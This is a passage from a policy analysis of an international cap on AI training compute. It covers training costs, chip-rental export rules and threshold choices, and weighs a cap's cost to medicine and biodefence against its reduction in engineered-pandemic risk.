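MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around $1 million, which implies $10 million for 10^25 and $100 million for 10^26. Other evidence supports this rate within a factor of two. The estimated cost of Grok 4 matches it almost exactly, while DeepSeek's reported costs imply $1.7 million per 10^24 FLOP, or $17 million for 10^25. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which also fits MIRI's rate if the model used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch estimates.

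These figures cover the computation for a final training run. They leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, which could cost a new developer more than the run.

A 10^24 FLOP run costs less than the Active Site laboratory trial, and a university group with a large grant, a small company or almost any government could pay for one. A 10^25 run is too expensive for most universities but not for a well-funded start-up, a medium-sized state or a large firm from another industry, such as the oil company Aramco. A 10^26 run is affordable mostly to large technology companies, the best-funded AI developers and wealthy states. A lone attacker could not afford a run at any of these levels, but a state weapons programme probably could.

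The price also falls as chips improve. Epoch expects a dollar to buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, a run that costs $10 million now would cost about $4.6 million in three years, even without better training methods.

### Who can get the chips

Chip controls already affect who can train at this scale. The November 2026 US rule on renting overseas chips to Chinese companies requires a licence above the equivalent of about 760 H100s at a data centre. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, that many chips would take about six weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP and 15 months to perform 10^25. A Chinese developer renting at a single site could therefore reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 without a licence, but would struggle to reach the EU's line of 10^25 before its model was out of date.

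The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing suppliers have ninety days to obtain licences, according to ChinaTalk. It covers companies with Chinese parents, as well as intermediaries who knowingly serve them. US officials expect about a hundred more licence applications a year, which suggests that licensing large clusters is manageable when a few suppliers control the chips.

It also has large gaps. It does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos, so officials would have to verify that a customer was not training a language model on the same chips.

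A cap on training compute can involve countries that host chips but have no major AI developer. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that the White House had said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Neither Thailand nor Malaysia appears in the table of developers, but a compute treaty would need both to admit inspectors.

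The American export rule restricts developers by nationality and, unlike a cap, leaves American companies free to train models of any size. It may reduce the number of Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP without setting a general limit on training compute. It also gives China a reason to develop its own chips, which American export rules could not control.

### A high line or a low one

The table brings together the costs and the counts, leaving out models without a compute estimate at 10^26 and above.

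| Ceiling, FLOP | Cost of a run at the ceiling | Known models above it, mid-2025 | Known developers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1 million to $2 million | Probably over 100 | At least 16 |
| 10^25 | $10 million to $17 million | About 33, with 22 uncertain | 12 |
| 10^26 | About $100 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10^27 | About $1 billion | None | None |

A high cap affects only a few rich companies with large, visible sites. Lowering it blocks more of the models that might help someone make a weapon, but requires inspecting universities, start-ups and many more countries.

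Existing law offers little guidance on where the danger starts. A reader commenting on MIRI's discussion of thresholds notes that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's line, and thinks both numbers were determined more by political feasibility than by safety analysis.

The EU's 10^25 FLOP line looks like a workable compromise based on the number of developers it would cover, but it would give only limited protection against another model like Claude Opus 4. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a cap at that level starting in November 2026 would keep developers from training a comparable model for three to twenty months, depending on how much compute Opus 4 took. If it falls tenfold each year, they could probably train one under the cap already. A 10^24 FLOP cap would protect for longer but cover at least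 three times as many models.

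## AI in medicine and biodefence: what a cap below the frontier would cost

A compute cap that keeps developers from training a model useful to weapons-makers also keeps them from training one useful to drug companies, because the same general model serves both. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates misuse of its models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information behind a biological weapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. How much is lost depends partly on what a treaty does with existing models.

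### Three different losses

The most obvious loss is the stronger models that nobody would train. Their value is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody has used them.

A treaty could also take away models that scientists already use. Miotti's draft would do this by banning possession of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would not, and it invites exemptions for medical technology.

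Under MIRI's draft, existing models would remain, but developers could not replace them with equally large new ones or improve them much. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would still let developers add new knowledge. A model with 100 billion active parameters could train on about 170 billion more tokens, roughly a decade of new biomedical papers (assuming 1.5 million papers a year at 10,000 tokens each). Improving the models' reasoning would be harder. Reflection probably used more than eighty times the limit on reinforcement learning for its Beam model.

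AI's achievements in medicine so far have all come from existing models, so they are good evidence of what we would lose by withdrawing those models, but only a rough guide to the value of the next ones.

### The enzyme system that Claude reported

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. An agent noticed a series of short repeating sequences beside one of the 20, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing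 tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Nobody yet knows what the system does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, so Anthropic claims only that the repeats and a neighbouring protein of unknown function are new. Other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic published it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but told the UN Security Council that it might have uses in gene therapy.

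A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He thinks Claude may have learned from his material in training, but finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the company suggested.

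Whichever account is right, the case is weak evidence that a cap would set medicine back much. If the Copenhagen group already had the finding, other scientists would have learned of it once the group published, and Claude only made it known sooner. Claude did work fast, as Anthropic says the same search would take an expert weeks or months. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and that work has hardly begun.

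### Binders, spectra and brain cells

Anthropic has better evidence from protein design. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Specialists have traditionally taken weeks or months to design a small protein that does this, called a binder. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude designed binders for 15 target proteins with almost no human guidance. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

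| Who designed the proteins | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical campaigns, by Anthropic's estimate | 10% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% |

Independent laboratory tests make this much stronger evidence than the enzyme. The comparison with people is less exact, because Anthropic took the typical rate from a public database rather than giving a human team the same targets and computing budget. Each session covering all the targets could use up to 12,500 H100 hours, worth about $25,000 at $2 an hour.

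The table also suggests how much a stronger model adds. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.8 by about four percentage points when both worked on all the targets at once. Letting Mythos Preview take one target at a time added another eight, but those runs also had about three times as much chip time and included two extra targets. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein that several major anti-inflammatory drugs block, where Mythos Preview failed. The weaker model therefore provided most of the improvement over typical campaigns, and a treaty that let people keep existing models would preserve that improvement.

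Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one chemical sample. Claude returned its two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. The laboratory's finished report had taken four days, but much of that was waiting, and the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the analyses. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory put it at 96.33%. In a follow-up task, Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared when only two had, then corrected itself. One routine sample isn't enough to tell how often Claude would make a mistake and not catch it.

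According to Hindustan Times, in October OpenAI and its partners used about 2,000 agents to analyse existing data on roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The analysis was fast, but its medical value will depend on whether any of the clues hold up.

Safeguards already block some of these benefits. When Anthropic published the binder results in August, the public could not use its most capable model, Claude Fable 5, for protein design. The company began giving vetted scientists more access in September. For ordinary researchers, a cap would remove only the capabilities that developers would otherwise have let them use.

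### What a cap would leave alone

AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has probably done more for biology than any chatbot, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own chips. Even at peak speed, those chips would have performed less than 10^22 FLOP in that time, which is under a hundredth of the lowest cap in the draft treaties.

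Small models can also help with the kind of discovery that Anthropic announced. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna and her colleagues combined AlphaFold 2's predicted structures with older software to find previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, which belong to a CRISPR system. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had collected over decades, and more computation would not have replaced those measurements.

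The larger biological models would also fit under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, though not all of them under 10^24.

However, specialist models need an expert or a general-purpose model to run them. In the binder trial, Claude chose where on each target to attach a protein, ran several open models and decided which designs to keep. This work normally takes experts days or weeks. A cap that spared specialist models could still slow progress in reducing that time.

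### Trials, approval and the cost of a delay

After finding a good binder, developers must still make it safely and in quantity, test it in animals and people, and persuade regulators that it works. The process commonly takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the delay comes from policy and operations rather than a lack of scientific ability. Research & Development World reported that when the company announced a drug programme for neglected diseases, its life sciences lead did not say what would happen to promising candidates.

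Designing a vaccine faster sometimes saves little time. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. An AI model that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Design is a much bigger part of the problem for a disease such as HIV, which still has no vaccine after forty years of effort, so a stronger model might help far more there.

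Models could also improve the later stages. Anthropic wants Claude to help design trials and draft regulatory documents. The largest gain might come from choosing better candidates. If the success rate in human trials rose from 10% to 15%, the same number of trials would produce 50% more drugs. None of the results above tests whether AI can do this. OpenAI has begun using 21 unpublished experiments to test a related ability, predicting which hypotheses will succeed, according to the system card Turner quotes. A model that could predict this well would be useful to both a drug company and a weapons programme.

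If a cap delays the discovery of a drug by two years, patients will usually get it two years later, whether the trials take five years or ten. The delay would reach patients in the 2030s, when few people would connect it with the treaty. The loss would be smaller if hospitals and companies could not have run trials for the extra drug candidates found without a cap.

### Detection, vaccines and attribution

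AI can help defend against an outbreak by detecting it early, producing vaccines and treatments, and establishing whether someone caused it. Britain is working on all three. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports that the country's health services have expanded metagenomic surveillance, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one known germ. Fourteen departments and agencies track outbreaks on a shared system, which they relied on during a hantavirus outbreak this year. The government also credits a University of Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The vaccine is meant to protect against whole families of viruses.

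Attribution means identifying who was responsible for an attack. Genetic evidence can help by showing whether someone altered an organism. In the past year Britain ran its first computer exercise in detecting genetic engineering.

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the money is part of a £165 million programme, and that the other £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures. The lab will be an independent nonprofit. It will initially work on early detection and on faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

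OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million between them, but in model credits, access and technical support rather than cash. Credits probably cost a company much less than their stated value, and they introduce a future customer to its products. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf in Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, used to advise the Prime Minister on AI. The companies benefit if people believe that defence needs their best models, though none of this makes the lab a bad idea.

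### Does defence need the strongest models?

Much of biodefence, including sampling sewage, sequencing DNA, storing protective equipment and building vaccine factories, clearly works with existing AI models or none. Britain has committed more than £1.83 billion to a network of national biosecurity centres, about eighteen times its public funding for the AI lab.

The better argument for frontier models is that developers can give them to defenders first. A vaccine team with a stronger model than any attacker might prepare for threats before they appeared. Google DeepMind already works with outside groups on this basis, and The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships. A cap would remove that advantage, because neither side would get the stronger model.

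The advantage may be brief, however. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones in biology by the same four to seven months as in other fields, defenders would have less than a year before attackers could download a comparable model. They could use that time to design vaccines or improve detection software, but not to complete most trials or build factories. After that, the model would help both sides, and attackers may have the advantage in biology because they need only one method to work, while a government has to protect everyone.

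Defenders also have to deal with natural outbreaks, which a cap does not make less likely. A stronger model that helped contain an outbreak of Ebola or bird flu would save lives even if no one ever planned an attack. This makes a medical exemption valuable, but an exempt model would have to stay on guarded computers with vetted users, because otherwise it could help someone build the weapons the cap is meant to prevent.

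### Revenue is not the same as benefit

A cap could harm the wider economy more than it harms medicine. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In August Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Such figures usually project a recent month's revenue over a whole year, and they measure sales, not profit.

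Business adoption of AI has been less dramatic. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited US Census data showing that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. In a McKinsey survey published the same month, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier.

AI developers' revenue can understate the benefit of AI. Someone who would have paid $200 for a service and gets it for $20 gains $180 that appears in no company's accounts. Revenue can also overstate the benefit. If a firm spends $1 million on AI instead of $900,000 on software that did the job almost as well, most of the developer's income would otherwise have gone to another supplier. Revenue also leaves out harms, such as fraud that the models make easier.

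If a cap left existing models in use, their revenue would continue, and the cap's cost would be the extra benefit from the better models that developers would have trained. To use invented figures, suppose today's models provide $500 billion of benefit a year, and new models would raise that by 20% each year. A cap that stopped all improvement would cost $100 billion in the first year, $220 billion in the second and $364 billion in the third. Efficiency gains under the cap would reduce the loss, but the annual cost would probably still grow the longer the cap lasted.

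Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what would be lost under a compute cap. MIRI's staff acknowledge that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", but do not quantify it.

### An illustrative break-even

Without such an estimate, it is still possible to work out how much protection a cap would have to provide:

required fall in the yearly chance of a pandemic = yearly cost of the cap ÷ loss from one pandemic

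If a cap cost $100 billion a year and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the cap would have to reduce the yearly chance of a pandemic by one percentage point to break even, which is equivalent to preventing one a century. These figures are illustrative, though $10 trillion is roughly the scale of the output the world lost to COVID-19.

| Yearly cost of the cap | Loss from one pandemic | Required fall in yearly chance |
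|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1 points |
| $364 billion | $10 trillion | 3.6 points |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10 points |
| $100 billion | $100 trillion | 0.1 points |

A cap can remove at most the share of pandemic risk that it affects. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 2%, a quarter of that comes from models stronger than those already available to download, and a cap prevents 80% of that quarter. The yearly chance would fall by 0.4 percentage points. If a pandemic would cause a loss of $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $40 billion a year, less than the cost of a cap that takes $100 billion a year. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the reduction is worth $400 billion a year, four times the cost of the same cap. RAND's concern with attacks ten times as severe as COVID-19 therefore matters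 a great deal to whether a cap is worthwhile.

The starting risk is the least certain number. No engineered pandemic has happened, so there is little history from which to estimate the risk. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

The calculation so far also leaves out deaths. COVID-19 caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, according to the World Health Organization, and supporters of a cap would rightly include such a toll. Lives lost to delayed treatments belong in the calculation too. Suppose each year of a cap causes a one-year delay in treatments that would have saved 200,000 people annually, or about one in 300 of the world's deaths. The next table values every life at $1 million, far below the figure rich countries use.

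| Deaths included | Yearly cost of the cap | Loss from one pandemic | Required fall in yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 point |
| Pandemic deaths only | $100 billion | $25 trillion | 0.4 points |
| Deaths from delayed cures only | $300 billion | $10 trillion | 3 points |
| Both | $300 billion | $25 trillion | 1.2 points |

Counting deaths on only one side changes the answer more than sevenfold. Counting them on both sides gives an answer close to the original, but only because of the numbers chosen. If better models would lead to a treatment that prevented 5% of cancer deaths, each year of delay to that treatment alone would mean about 500,000 more deaths. If existing models could find the same treatment nearly as quickly, a cap would cause only a small fraction of those deaths.

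Other safeguards can also reduce the benefit of a cap. If DNA screening and better surveillance had already halved every part of the 2% risk in the example, the same cap would lower the yearly risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while holding back medicine and biodefence just as much.
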